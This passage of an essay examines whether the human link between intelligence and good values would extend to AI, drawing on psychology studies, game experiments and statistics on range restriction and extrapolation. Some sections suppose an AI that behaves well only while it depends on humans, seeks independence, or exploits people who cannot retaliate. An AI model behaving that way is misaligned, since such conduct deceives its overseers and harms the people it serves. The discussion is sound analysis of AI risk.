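| Compassion, without Project Talent (Stanek and Ones) | 3,021 | r = −0.01 | Caring, self-described |
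| Politeness (Stanek and Ones) | 7,747 | r = 0.00 | Behaviour, self-described |
| Altruism (Falk and colleagues) | about 80,000 | Modest and positive, with self-rated ability | Caring, self-described |
| Violent crime (Frisell and colleagues) | 700,514 men | Fewer convictions at higher ability | Behaviour |

The evidence doesn't establish premise 1. Most studies of self-described caring find no relation to intelligence, one very large survey of American teenagers finds a moderate relation, and a worldwide survey with weak measures finds a modest one. A true correlation between zero and 0.2 would fit all of these results, and the lower half of that range seems more likely. Aaronson's own impression that kindliness has nothing to do with intelligence or education is closer to the data than the argument people build on his essay.

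The evidence that more intelligent people have better values is stronger if "good values" means something other than benevolence. More intelligent people commit fewer violent crimes, and very gifted children seem to reason about moral questions unusually early. An optimist could base the argument about AI on either finding, but the conclusion would then be that more intelligent AI will behave well in circumstances like ours, or that it will understand morality well.

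Whether the correlation is 0 or 0.2 matters a great deal for extrapolation. The straight-line calculation assumed a correlation of 0.2, which made a very intelligent machine kinder than nearly everyone. With a correlation of −0.01, the same machine comes out a tenth of a standard deviation less kind than average, a negligible difference. If the correlation were zero, there would be no human trend in caring for an optimist to extend.

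## Why the human relation exists and whether its causes reach AI

We can expect the human link between intelligence and good conduct to hold in AI only as far as its causes do. Several causes are plausible, and all could be partly right. More intelligent people may have better ways than crime to get what they want. They may think further ahead in their dealings with others. Good health, schooling and upbringing may make people both more intelligent and better behaved. Finally, intelligent people may think more consistently about whom they ought to care for. Only this last explanation would account for intelligent people caring more about others, if they do. The other three would explain why they behave better, for which the human evidence is stronger.

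### Better lawful options

Suppose two men each need £500 by Friday. One is an electrician who can take on extra jobs. The other has no trade, and nobody will hire him. The second man has more reason to steal, even if he is just as considerate as the electrician. Intelligence test scores predict fairly well who will finish school and find well-paid work, so people who score higher are more often in the electrician's position.

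The economists Gould, Weinberg and Mustard compared American counties between 1979 and 1997 and found that crime rose where the wages of less educated men fell. Those men hadn't become less intelligent, so at least part of the difference in crime between people with good and bad prospects seems to come from the prospects themselves.

An AI system has no lawful options of its own today, because it can't own property or sign a contract. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett suggests that if AIs had legal rights, one whose goals differed from ours could work in exchange for property and pursue its goals within existing institutions. Since trade can benefit both sides, he thinks such AIs might well be good for humans on balance. He compares them with genetically engineered humans, who would presumably also become more intelligent than ordinary people and better at deceiving.

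This argument doesn't require AI to be kind, which makes it more robust than most optimistic arguments. But the comparison with engineered humans may make the arrangement look safer than it is, because engineered humans would presumably still have human instincts. Ability can also improve an agent's unlawful options. A clever electrician is not much better than anyone else at robbing a bank and escaping, so his cleverness mostly improves his lawful prospects. An AI that could break into any bank's computers undetected would have less reason to earn money lawfully.

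A superintelligence might not go on trading with humans either. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant can still gain by employing him, because he frees her to see clients. In the same way, humans might have something to sell to an AI that did everything better. But the assistant needs a desk, and if the lawyer could earn more by renting it to somebody else, she would do better without him. Humans need land, food and energy, and the benefits of trade don't guarantee that our work would always be worth the resources we need to stay alive.

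### Cooperation among people who will meet again

Intelligent people may also behave well because they see that cheating will hurt them later. Economists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A selfish player defects if they play only once, but if they will probably play again, a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later.

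Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested whether intelligence helps people cooperate in such games. They recruited 792 students from the University of Warwick. In the main treatment, students took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play for money, with the higher scorers in one session and the lower scorers in another. The researchers didn't tell the students how they had formed the groups. When they later asked roughly 100 of them, only one or two guessed that it had to do with intelligence.

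In each round, the two players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. The players then moved on to new partners.

Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect, and then defects for the rest of the game. If you always cooperate, you can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points. If you defect from the start, you get 50 points once and then 25 points in each of the three further rounds you can expect, which makes 125. You have gained two points in the first round and lost 69 afterwards. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating with this partner pays whenever

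48/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.08

The two groups began by cooperating at similar rates. As they gained experience, the higher scorers came to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time, while the lower scorers stayed at about 40%. Proto and colleagues estimate that a student in a session of lower scorers earned about three points less per round than they would have in a mixed session.

Greater kindness doesn't seem to be why the higher scorers cooperated more. The researchers asked the students whether they cooperated because it felt right or because it made them feel nice, and found no significant difference between the groups. When they lowered the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one session of higher scorers.

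By the formula, a 50% chance of another round should still be enough. But it assumes that your partner will return your cooperation, and a player can't know that in advance. Cooperating with someone who always defects costs you 13 points, because you earn 12 instead of 25 in the first round. With a 75% chance of another round, finding a cooperative partner is worth 192 − 125 = 67 points, so the risk pays if at least 16% of partners are cooperative:

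13/(13 + 67) ≈ 0.16

When the chance of another round is 50%, cooperating with a cooperative partner earns only 21 points more than defecting, and at least 38% of partners would have to be cooperative for cooperation to be the better choice on average. This may be why cooperation was harder to establish in the shorter games.

Intelligence helped most when players had to resist a small immediate gain. Lower scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues connect this with "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. In the stag hunt, a game where breaking an agreement brings no immediate gain, the two groups cooperated about equally. The higher scorers were no more forgiving, and punished defectors at least as often as the lower scorers did.

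Foresight within the game can't be the whole explanation. Proto and colleagues mention an earlier study by Burks and colleagues in which players decided how much money to send to a stranger, who could then send some back. More intelligent players sent more, and when responding, they returned more to generous partners and less to stingy ones. They played only once, so returning money couldn't bring them any later benefit. They may have cared about fairness, or they may have been following a habit from ordinary life, in which people usually do meet again.

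### When the other side cannot retaliate

Now suppose that your partner has to cooperate whatever you do. Over four rounds, defecting every time would earn you 200 points instead of the 192 you would get by cooperating, and would cut your partner's total from 192 to 48. Defecting would earn you more however long the game lasted, because you would get 50 points in each round instead of 48. A selfish player with perfect foresight would cooperate with a partner who could retaliate and exploit one who couldn't.

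Weakness isn't always fatal, though. If *q* is the chance that your partner can retaliate, defecting throughout brings you an expected

125q + 200(1 − q) = 200 − 75q

This is less than 192 if *q* is more than about 11%. With so little to gain from cheating, even a small risk of retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile. But if a lone defector earned 80 points instead of 50, the chance of retaliation would have to be at least 78%. Humans who could barely threaten an AI might therefore be safe if it had little use for their property, but not if it had much to gain from taking their land or power stations.

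An AI that plans ahead has a reason to treat humans well, whatever its goals, as long as it depends on us for electricity and repairs. But it also has a reason to become less dependent on us. If it expects to become independent later, its good conduct before then is weak evidence of how it will behave afterward.

Knowing that a partner is less able can reduce cooperation even when both sides can retaliate. When Proto and colleagues mixed higher and lower scorers without telling them, cooperation rose among both groups and their earnings converged, so the more able players evidently didn't exploit the others. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about both partners' cognitive ability. More able players became less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma when they knew their partner was less able, which the researchers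 attribute to a loss of trust. In another game, where both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome, more able players tried to force their preferred outcome.

This result is discouraging because an AI would know that it was dealing with humans. But the abler players in the prisoner's dilemma were protecting themselves against partners they considered unreliable, and an AI that could predict humans very well might have less need for such protection.

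### Health, schooling and upbringing

Lead from old paint and petrol fumes damages children's brains. It lowers their scores on intelligence tests and seems to make it harder for them to control their impulses. Wright and colleagues (2008) followed 250 people in Cincinnati from before birth and found that those with more lead in their blood as children were arrested more often as adults. Lead could therefore make intelligence and good conduct go together even if neither affected the other.

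Schooling is another possible common cause. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by between one and five points. Lochner and Moretti (2004) found that when American states made teenagers stay at school longer, the extra schooling reduced crime. Some of that reduction may have come from better wages, so this explanation overlaps with the one about lawful options.

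An experiment in Ypsilanti, Michigan, shows that upbringing can improve conduct without a lasting gain in measured intelligence. In the 1960s, researchers randomly assigned 123 children from poor families to a good preschool, the Perry Preschool, or to no preschool. The preschool raised the children's IQ scores at first, but the gain faded within a few years. Yet by age 40, 36% of those who had attended had been arrested at least five times, compared with 55% of the others. The study was small, but because the assignment was random, the families' choices are unlikely to explain the result.

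None of this carries over directly to AI models, which have no childhood or body. The nearest equivalent to a good preschool is the work developers put into a model's character, not training it on more chips to make it more capable. If developers improve character and ability at the same time, the two will rise together, but they can also change separately, as conduct and measured ability did in the preschool children.

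### The escalator of reason

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that evolution gave humans an urge to help their relatives and those who help them in return, and that reasoning then extended that urge to others.

Suppose a villager wants a larger share of the harvest. Saying that he wants it won't persuade his neighbours, so he points out that he has the most children to feed. If a neighbour later has more children, he can't consistently object when she asks for the larger share. A thoughtful villager may then wonder why the rule should apply only within the village, since children in the next valley get just as hungry. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it can't tell in advance how far it will take them.

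The psychologist Steven Pinker applies this idea to history in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, a rise known as the Flynn effect. An average teenager today would score around 130 by the standards of 1910. The largest gains were in abstract reasoning. Pinker suggests that people who are used to thinking abstractly find it easier to step outside their own position and imagine being somebody else. He proposes that a "moral Flynn effect" helps to explain why violence declined and why minorities, women and animals gained protection.

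The historical evidence for this is weak. Many things changed during the century, and Pinker himself also credits stronger states, trade, women's growing influence and wider contact with other cultures. Test scores were already rising in countries that went on to fight the Second World War. Psychologists also disagree about how much of the rise reflects greater intelligence and how much reflects practice with the kind of puzzle in the tests. Scores have fallen among Norwegian men born after the mid-1970s, but Norwegians haven't become noticeably crueller. The statisticians Cirillo and Taleb dispute even the decline of war. They argue that enormous wars are so rare that a few peaceful decades can't show that such wars have become less likely.

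Gwern's essay *The Narrowing Circle* (2012) questions whether people's moral concern has steadily expanded. Our ancestors believed they owed a great deal to gods, spirits and the dead, whom most modern people no longer include in their moral concern. One could reply that leaving them out corrects a mistake, since gods don't exist and the dead can't suffer. But then we are counting every expansion as moral progress and every contraction as the correction of an error, so no history could show moral decline.

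Even if Singer and Pinker are right about humans, their explanation has the same gap as Aaronson's argument about education. It starts with a villager who already cares about his own children. A commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* likewise argues that knowledge makes people better because most of them already have moral goals. A language model that had picked up real sympathy from human writing could extend it by reflection, as people do, but an AI that cared about nobody would have no sympathy to extend.

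Pinker adds the conditions that the people reasoning care about their own well-being and live among others who can affect it and argue with them. Singer's villager justifies himself to his neighbours because he needs their agreement. An AI that nobody could harm or refuse would have no such need. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argue that reason by itself can show that everyone's good matters equally. Their argument would apply to any rational agent, but it is a version of moral realism and faces the same difficulties.

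### Sumner's trend and the cats and chickens

In *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025), a debate at the LessOnline conference for the Doom Debates podcast, Sumner defended his expectation that AI will become more ethical. Peter McCluskey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, replied first to brief remarks Sumner had made in a conversation with Soares, and then to the debate.

As McCluskey understands him, Sumner follows the philosopher Richard Rorty in holding that moral claims can be true only relative to a society and its history, so he isn't a standard moral realist. He still thinks that an unaligned AI, one that didn't adopt its makers' values, would probably be more ethical than an aligned one. For example, an AI that the Nazis built and gave their values would have hated Jews, while one that escaped those values would have had more sympathy for them. Our own culture is probably making moral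 mistakes too, and a wiser AI might correct them.

McCluskey considers this partly right, but thinks it probably depends on contradictions within Nazi morality. A Nazi who believed that Germany should honour its war veterans, for example, had trouble justifying the persecution of Jewish veterans, and a clever reasoner could have used that belief to argue against the persecution. An AI that wants only titanium cubes has no such contradiction to resolve. Rorty's view raises a further problem for Sumner, because if moral truth depends on a society's history, it is unclear why an AI with a very different history would arrive at anything we would recognise as an improvement.

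McCluskey divides Sumner's optimism into two claims, that powerful agents will cooperate with one another and that they will include humans. The results from repeated games support this division, because such agents can punish one another for cheating but might not need to fear us. McCluskey notes that cooperation has been growing since single cells combined into larger organisms. But cooperation within a group doesn't necessarily protect outsiders, since a fox's cells cooperate with one another and the fox still preys on rabbits.

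Hopes that AI will include us in its moral circle rest largely on the idea that humanity's own circle keeps expanding. McCluskey points out that we measure economic progress by fairly objective standards, such as life expectancy, but judge the moral circle by the values we happen to hold now, so the trend would look just as good if our values were only following fashion. He also observes that children have much less freedom to wander than they had when he was young, almost as if they were zoo animals whose keepers cared more about safety than happiness. He can easily imagine an AI treating us like that, in which case we might hate our lives even though we were inside its moral circle.

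McCluskey suggests looking at how humans treat cats and chickens as a guide to relations between beings with very different cognitive abilities. Many people feed their cats well and pay for their operations, while farms keep chickens in crowded sheds. Neither animal can retaliate, so the difference can't come from a balance of power. Treating a cat well costs its owner a modest amount and provides company, whereas treating every chicken well would make meat and eggs more expensive. If cost matters more than ethical insight, as he believes, AI's treatment of us could depend on how much we cost to keep, unless the AI had altruistic goals.

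McCluskey also thinks people protect animals partly to show others that they are cooperative. This signal became more useful as people left small towns and dealt more often with strangers. Dogs make better signals than octopuses because a dog can show gratitude and the neighbours can see how its owner treats it. Superintelligences might likewise judge one another by how they treated humans, but he sees no obvious reason why they would. They wouldn't need the signal if they could inspect one another's goals directly.

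The comparison with farm animals leaves out that people are building AI and can try to influence its goals, whereas chickens could not influence what humans want. McCluskey thinks uncertainty about moral trends should be enough to bring a sensible person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe below 90%. He says that lowering it to 50% or less requires examining the goals that developers are likely to train AIs to follow.

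### Which causes could apply to a machine

The causes that depend least on human nature are having good lawful options and being able to foresee consequences. Both could influence almost any intelligent agent, but they give it a self-interested reason to behave well without making it care about anyone. Both also stop working if the agent becomes much more powerful than everyone it deals with.

| Cause | Does it need human instincts? | Does it need rough equality of power? | Could it hold for any intelligent agent? |
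|---|---|---|---|
| Better lawful options | No, but the agent must want things it can get lawfully | Yes, with those who enforce the law | Yes, while crime pays less than work |
| Foresight in repeated dealings | No | Yes, enough for the other side to retaliate | Yes, towards partners who can retaliate |
| Health, schooling and upbringing | Yes, along with a human body and childhood | No | No, though training might play a similar part |
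| Consistent reflection | Yes, or some other source of sympathy | Partly, because the need to justify oneself to others helps | Only if reason alone can motivate concern for others |
| Kindness as a signal to allies | Not necessarily | Yes, among the allies, but not with those they treat kindly | Possibly, if allies can't check one another's goals directly |

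## What statistics permits from a narrow sample

Knowing why intelligence and good values go together in humans would be the best guide to whether they will go together in AI. Nobody knows the reason for certain, so an optimist may try to extrapolate from the human correlation alone. Psychologists do something similar when they estimate how well an entrance exam predicts performance among all applicants using data only from those who passed, and they have a standard formula for doing so.

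### A correction that favours optimists

A law school that wants to know how well its entrance test predicts grades can only study the students it admitted, because only they have grades. Their test scores cover a restricted range, so the correlation will look weak even if the test is good. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks the people who passed. The mistake is to assume that the correlation in part of a group is the same in the whole group.

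Treating the correlation among humans as the correlation among all minds is the same mistake. But this needn't trouble optimists, because in the law school example the mistake makes the link look weaker than it is.

The usual remedy comes from Edward Thorndike's son Robert, who was also a psychologist. Let *r* be the correlation in the narrow group, and let *u* be the standard deviation of test scores in the wider group divided by the standard deviation in the narrow one. Thorndike's "Case 2" formula estimates the correlation *R* in the wider group:

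R = ru / √[1 + r²(u² − 1)]

As an illustration, take a correlation of 0.10 among humans, and suppose that ability varies three times as widely among humans and future AI systems together:

R = (0.10 × 3) / √(1 + 0.01 × 8) = 0.30 / √1.08 ≈ 0.29

The correlation almost triples. If both traits are measured in human standard deviations, each extra unit of ability brings 0.10 units of benevolence, and everything else that makes people more or less kind contributes a variance of 0.99. In the wider group, the slope and this other variance stay the same, but ability has three times the standard deviation, so it accounts for a variance in benevolence of 0.3² = 0.09 instead of 0.01.

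If humans were a narrow sample only because their intelligence varies so little, we should expect a stronger correlation between intelligence and good values in the wider group. Critics need to argue instead that the sample is narrow because it includes only one kind of mind.

The formula helps optimists less if the human correlation is close to zero, as most personality research suggests. A correlation of exactly zero stays at zero whatever *u* is, but a tiny one can become large while keeping its sign. If ability varied 100 times as widely among all minds as among humans, a human correlation of 0.01 would become 0.71, and one of −0.01 would become −0.71. The prediction for AI would depend on the sign of a correlation too small to matter in everyday life.

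### What the correction takes for granted

Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel (2016) explain in *A Comparison of Three Approaches* that Thorndike's formula requires the relation to follow a straight line, with the same amount of scatter all along it. Le and Schmidt (2006) note that the formula also applies only when people entered the narrow group solely because of their scores on the predictor, which here is ability.

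In the bread example, the correction improves the estimate but leaves it too low, because the relation is not quite a straight line. The correlation among the three largest households was 0.5. Household size varies about 1.7 times as much among all five, so the formula gives 0.71, but the true figure was 0.8. Each extra person was associated with half a loaf more among the larger households and 0.8 of a loaf more among all five.

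The correction can be cancelled entirely if equally able minds vary more in benevolence in the wider group than they do among humans. Suppose they vary three times as much at every level of ability. The correlation then falls by about a factor of three, from 0.30 back to 0.10. That much variation is quite possible, since developers could give equally capable systems very different goals, whereas evolution gave all humans much the same ones.

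Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, tested the formula on real data that broke its assumptions. They had the test scores of 913 schoolchildren, so they knew the true correlations. They pretended to admit only some of the children, often using a second test as well as the one they were studying, and applied the correction to those who got in. Even when they admitted 70% of the children, the corrected figure could be wrong by 37%. In five of their six data sets, it was still usually better than no correction. In the sixth, the line became steeper and the scatter smaller among high scorers, and the correction overshot so badly that the uncorrected figure was nearly always closer to the truth.

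The formula's error depends on the ratio of the slope to the scatter around the line. The formula is exact if this ratio is the same in both groups, and it overshoots if the ratio is higher in the narrow group. It would therefore overstate the link for AI if kindness rose with intelligence among humans but levelled off above the human range.

The requirement about selection is the hardest to meet. Humans weren't selected from all possible minds for falling within a certain range of ability, and they share bodies, ancestors and childhoods that machines lack. Statisticians have methods for cases where selection depended on something other than ability, such as a university admissions interview. In simulations by Pfaffel and colleagues, methods that treat the rejected applicants' grades as missing data did better in such cases than Thorndike's formula. But these methods use the rejected applicants'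 test and interview scores, and we have no comparable data on AI systems that don't exist yet.

Even the value of *u* is a guess. Researchers who study job performance face a milder version of this problem. They often don't know how much ability varies among everyone who applied, although those applicants exist and could be tested. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* warns that these researchers have to extrapolate from other studies, and that a correction is legitimate only if the estimates of variation are accurate for both groups.

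### A straight line carried too far

The correction estimates how strongly two traits are correlated. To predict how kind a particular machine will be, an optimist has to extend the line fitted to human data to that machine's level of ability, and this extrapolation is even less reliable than the correction.

Suppose researchers test 10,000 people and find that each standard deviation of ability goes with 0.10 standard deviations of benevolence. A straight line predicts that a machine 20 standard deviations above the human average in ability will be 2 standard deviations above it in benevolence. Now suppose the true relation bends down very slightly:

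benevolence = 0.10 × ability − 0.01 × ability²

The invented figures in the table compare the two.

| Ability (SDs above the human average) | Benevolence on the straight line | Benevolence on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 2.00 | −2.00 |

The most able person among 10,000 would typically be a little under 4 standard deviations above average, so nobody in the sample would reach the point where the curve turns down. Using ordinary statistical methods, researchers would detect the bend within the human range in only about three out of ten such studies. To detect it in four out of five, they would need about 39,000 people per study. An upward bend of the same size would be equally hard to detect, and it would predict a benevolence of +6 for the machine.

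The usual margin of error would not reveal this. For the straight line, the 95% confidence interval at 20 standard deviations runs from about 1.6 to 2.4, which excludes both −2 and +6. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, explain that such an interval accounts for chance in the sample but depends on the assumption that the line is straight. In their example, a model in which each extra year of education adds $1,000 to a person's income also implies that 50 more years would add $50,000.

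King and Zeng also prove that the danger grows with distance. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that agree at a point x₀ in the middle of the data. If their slopes are never steeper than L₁ and L₂, then at any other point x

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − x₀|

This limits how far apart the predictions can be, and the limit rises in proportion to the distance from the data. Over the range in the table, the straight line has a slope of 0.10 and the curve is never steeper than 0.30, so at 20 standard deviations they could differ by up to 8, though they differ by 4. Two models can also agree far from the data, but the data can't show that they do.

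A larger sample would help with part of this problem. The largest studies of personality and crime include hundreds of thousands of people, easily enough to detect the bend in the table. But the relation might be straight up to the level of the cleverest human and bend only above it. No sample of humans, however large, could reveal that. King and Zeng conclude that in such a case, looking for a better model is futile without better data, a better theory or a different question. For the optimist, a better theory would have to explain why intelligence makes people kinder.

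The meaning of "20 standard deviations" is also unclear. Test makers rank people and then assign scores that follow a bell curve, usually with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 130 means someone did better than about 98% of people. By the same rule, 20 standard deviations above average would be an IQ of 400, which fewer than one person in 10⁸⁸ would reach. Since only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, such a score can't describe a rank among humans.

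One could instead measure a machine by, for example, how many problems it solves in an hour, and convert the result into standard deviations. Suppose each standard deviation of human ability doubled a person's speed. A machine a million times faster than the average person would then be about 20 standard deviations above average, and the straight line would predict a benevolence of +2. If each standard deviation multiplied speed by ten instead, the same machine would be only 6 above average, and the prediction would be +0.6. We can't tell from test scores which conversion is right outside the human range, so even whether the line is straight depends on the choice of scale.

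### Three families of minds

Sampling only one kind of mind causes a different problem, which arises even if every relationship is linear and everyone agrees on the scale. For example, a population could contain three equally large families of minds: humans, A-machines and B-machines, with average abilities 0, 5 and 10 human standard deviations above the human average. Within each family, ability and good values each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.10.

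Suppose the families' average benevolence is 0, −1 and −2. To find the correlation among all these minds, add the variation within families to the variation between them:

- The variance of ability is 1 + 50/3 ≈ 17.67.
- The variance of benevolence is 1 + 2/3 ≈ 1.67.
- The covariance, which measures how the two traits vary together, is 0.10 − 10/3 ≈ −3.23.

r = −3.23 / √(17.67 × 1.67) ≈ −0.60

More intelligent minds are slightly kinder within every family, but much less kind across all the families together. If the averages are 0, 1 and 2 instead, the covariance is 0.10 + 10/3 ≈ 3.43 and the overall correlation is about +0.63. The human data are the same in both cases, so someone who had studied only humans could not tell which was true, even after testing every person alive.

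Thorndike's formula doesn't help, because it assumes that both families of machines lie on a continuation of the human line, which is what the two sides disagree about. Ability varies about 4.2 times as much across all three families as among humans, so the formula raises the correlation from 0.10 to 0.39. That would be correct if the families' averages for benevolence were 0, 0.5 and 1, which would put both families of machines exactly on that line.

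Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and it occurs in real data. A commenter on the essay *Why the tails come apart* (2014) points out that less religious countries tend to be healthier, even though religious people tend to live longer within many rich countries. Someone who studied only one of those rich countries would wrongly guess that more religious countries are healthier.

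The sample size for a comparison between families of minds, such as humans and language models, is the number of families researchers have studied, not the number of individuals. A billion humans still provide only one average for ability and one for benevolence. Together these make a single point, and a line through a single point can have any slope. People who think language models resemble humans in effect claim that the models lie close to the line relating ability to benevolence among humans, because they learned from human writing. That may be true, but the evidence for it has to come from language models.

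### Correlations that selection creates

The way people enter a sample can create a correlation that doesn't exist in the population they came from. The human correlation between intelligence and good values, which we have so far treated as sound, could have arisen this way.

A hypothetical employer has 400 job applicants. Half are clever and half are kind, and the two traits are unrelated, so there are 100 people with each combination. The employer turns away only the 100 who are neither. Of the 300 people it hires, 200 are clever, and half of those are kind. The other 100 are not clever, and all of them are kind, because otherwise they wouldn't have got the job. The correlation between cleverness and kindness is zero among the applicants but −0.5 among the employees, so a new colleague could easily conclude that clever people are less kind in general.

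People select their friends and acquaintances in much the same way. *Are smart people's personal experiences biased against general intelligence?* applies this to Taleb, a statistician who disputes that war has declined. The essay suggests that he mostly associates with people who are intelligent, share his concern with rare, extreme events, or both. Among these people, the two traits would seem opposed even if they aren't in general. The same effect could explain the stereotype that clever people are edgy and mean, at least among those who avoid anyone both dull and unpleasant.

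Selection can also create the pattern that optimists expect. Suppose a village with the same mixture of 400 people drives out everyone who is both clever and unkind, because such people are the most dangerous. All the clever people who remain are kind, but only half of the others are, so the correlation between cleverness and kindness is now +0.5. If human societies have done something like this for long enough, clever people might be kinder today even if intelligence never made anyone kind. Machines that nobody had screened this way would not share the pattern.

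Teachers may have produced a similar result when they chose pupils for Terman's study. Suppose 400 children fall into the same four equal groups, and teachers choose only those who are both clever and well behaved. All 100 chosen children behave well, compared with 100 of the 300 who were not chosen. The gifted group looks three times as likely to behave well, although clever children in general behave no better than the rest. Companies also choose which AI models to release, so comparisons among models can be distorted in the same way.

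Restricting only the range of ability in a sample weakens a straight-line correlation between ability and good values but leaves the slope unchanged, so Thorndike's formula can correct the correlation. When selection depends on both traits, the slope also changes and can reverse, and the formula will then make a false correlation larger.

### The cleverest are rarely the kindest

Even a real correlation is a limited guide to extreme cases. Height helps in basketball, and the average player in the NBA, the top American league, is about 6 feet 7 inches tall. Yet thousands of taller American men don't play in it, and the best players are not the tallest. *Why the tails come apart* explains that this happens whenever other things matter too. The tallest people are so few that probably none of them is also exceptionally agile and coordinated, but some of the many people who are slightly shorter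 will be.

In the essay's example, 10 people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and about 500 are 3 above. If intelligence correlates with benevolence at 0.2, the group of 10 will average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in benevolence, and the group of 500 will average 0.6. But the kindest person in the larger group will typically be about 3.6 above the mean, compared with about 2.3 in the smaller group. A larger group is more likely to include someone who is very kind for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

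Optimists can accept all of this, because the cleverest group is still the kindest on average. The effect means that the most capable AI probably won't be the most benevolent one, even if intelligence keeps helping at high levels. About one in five people 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence would still be less kind than the average person. One badly motivated system could do a lot of damage if it were among the most capable.

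The same effect is a problem for anyone who trains AI to score well on a measure of kindness. Scores may correlate with real kindness among ordinary systems, but the system with the highest score may have earned it by being good at the test. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target.

However, people at the extreme in one field are sometimes at the extreme in others too. *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* discusses Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was a champion bodybuilder, a film star, a state governor and a property millionaire. If chance alone distributed 100,000 places at the top of the world's professions among 8 billion people, the expected number of people holding four of them would be about one in a hundred billion. The essay counts four or five such people, including Benjamin Franklin, and explains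 that one success leads to another. Bodybuilding made Schwarzenegger famous, fame got him film roles, and the films helped him win an election.

If intelligence and kindness reinforced each other in this way, they could remain linked at the extremes. The child at play who illustrated Railton's hypothesis may be an example, and an AI that developed as she does might become both highly intelligent and very kind. The essay's author doesn't know whether AI training works like this, and argues that it depends on what causes what during training, which nobody can infer from a correlation.

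### When a result can travel

Statisticians have worked out fairly precisely what someone needs to know about causes before carrying a finding from one population to another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, begin with a trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and ask what it reveals about New York, where people in their example are older. As an illustration, suppose the treatment cures an extra 10% of younger patients and an extra 40% of older ones. If half the people in Los Angeles are older, the average benefit there is 25%. If three quarters are older in New York, the benefit there should be

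0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 40% = 32.5%

This works if age is the only relevant difference between the two cities and the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both. The results for each age group then carry over, though the result for Los Angeles as a whole doesn't.

Suppose the researchers didn't record age and used skill in English instead, because older people in Los Angeles tend to speak it better. If New Yorkers learn English younger, a New Yorker will probably be younger than an equally skilled person in Los Angeles and respond differently to the treatment. Matching people by skill would give the wrong answer. Two situations can produce identical data and still need different calculations, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim call this "a causal, not statistical notion".

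Intelligence test scores may be like skill in English. If a secure childhood causes both high scores and kindness, a person's high score is evidence of such a childhood. But a machine's high score reflects something else, such as the amount of computing power used to train it, so we would learn nothing about its kindness by matching it with a human who has the same score.

Pearl and Bareinboim suggest drawing a diagram of what causes what and marking every point at which the two populations may differ. Anyone who leaves a point unmarked is claiming that both populations work the same way there, and has to defend that claim. A researcher can carry a finding over if she knows which relevant factors differ and how common they are in the new population, and has good reason to think that everything else affecting the outcome works the same way in both. If every point is marked, nothing learned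 in one population applies to the other.

Suppose, following Singer's account of how reasoning widens sympathy, that each standard deviation of ability raises benevolence by 0.10 in minds that already have some sympathy, and has no effect in minds without any. If 95% of humans have some sympathy, the average effect among humans is 0.095. If only 20% of future AI systems have some, the average effect among them is 0.02. To use this calculation, we would need to know that reasoning works in AI systems as it does in people, and what share of those systems have any sympathy. More data on humans can't tell us either.

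The optimist would also have to show that making people more intelligent makes them kinder before asking whether that benefit would carry over to machines. Pearl and Bareinboim mainly study how to transfer the results of experiments, in which researchers decide who gets the treatment. Most human evidence on intelligence and benevolence consists of correlations among people whose intelligence nobody changed.

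Pearl and Bareinboim also criticize people who only list what could go wrong. They think researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because naming a threat looks prudent and stating an assumption invites criticism. Critics of the inference from humans to AI have the easier task, because they can always name another way a machine might differ from a person. But a difference matters only if it affects the link between intelligence and kindness.

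### How much the human evidence is worth

Even with these problems, a correlation among humans can make a general link more likely, though it can't show that one exists. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the size of the change.

Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.2 that intelligence tends to make minds kinder in general, including the AI systems people are likely to build. If there is such a link, it would very probably appear in humans, so give a clear positive correlation among humans a probability of 0.9. If there isn't, humans might still show one because of their upbringing, instincts or circumstances, so give it a probability of 0.5. After learning that the human correlation is clearly positive, the probability of a general link should be

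(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 0.31

Imagine 100 equally likely ways the world could be. A general link exists in 20 of them, and humans show the correlation in 18 of those. Humans also show it in 40 of the 80 without a general link. Humans therefore show the correlation in 58 of the 100, and a general link exists in 18 of those 58.

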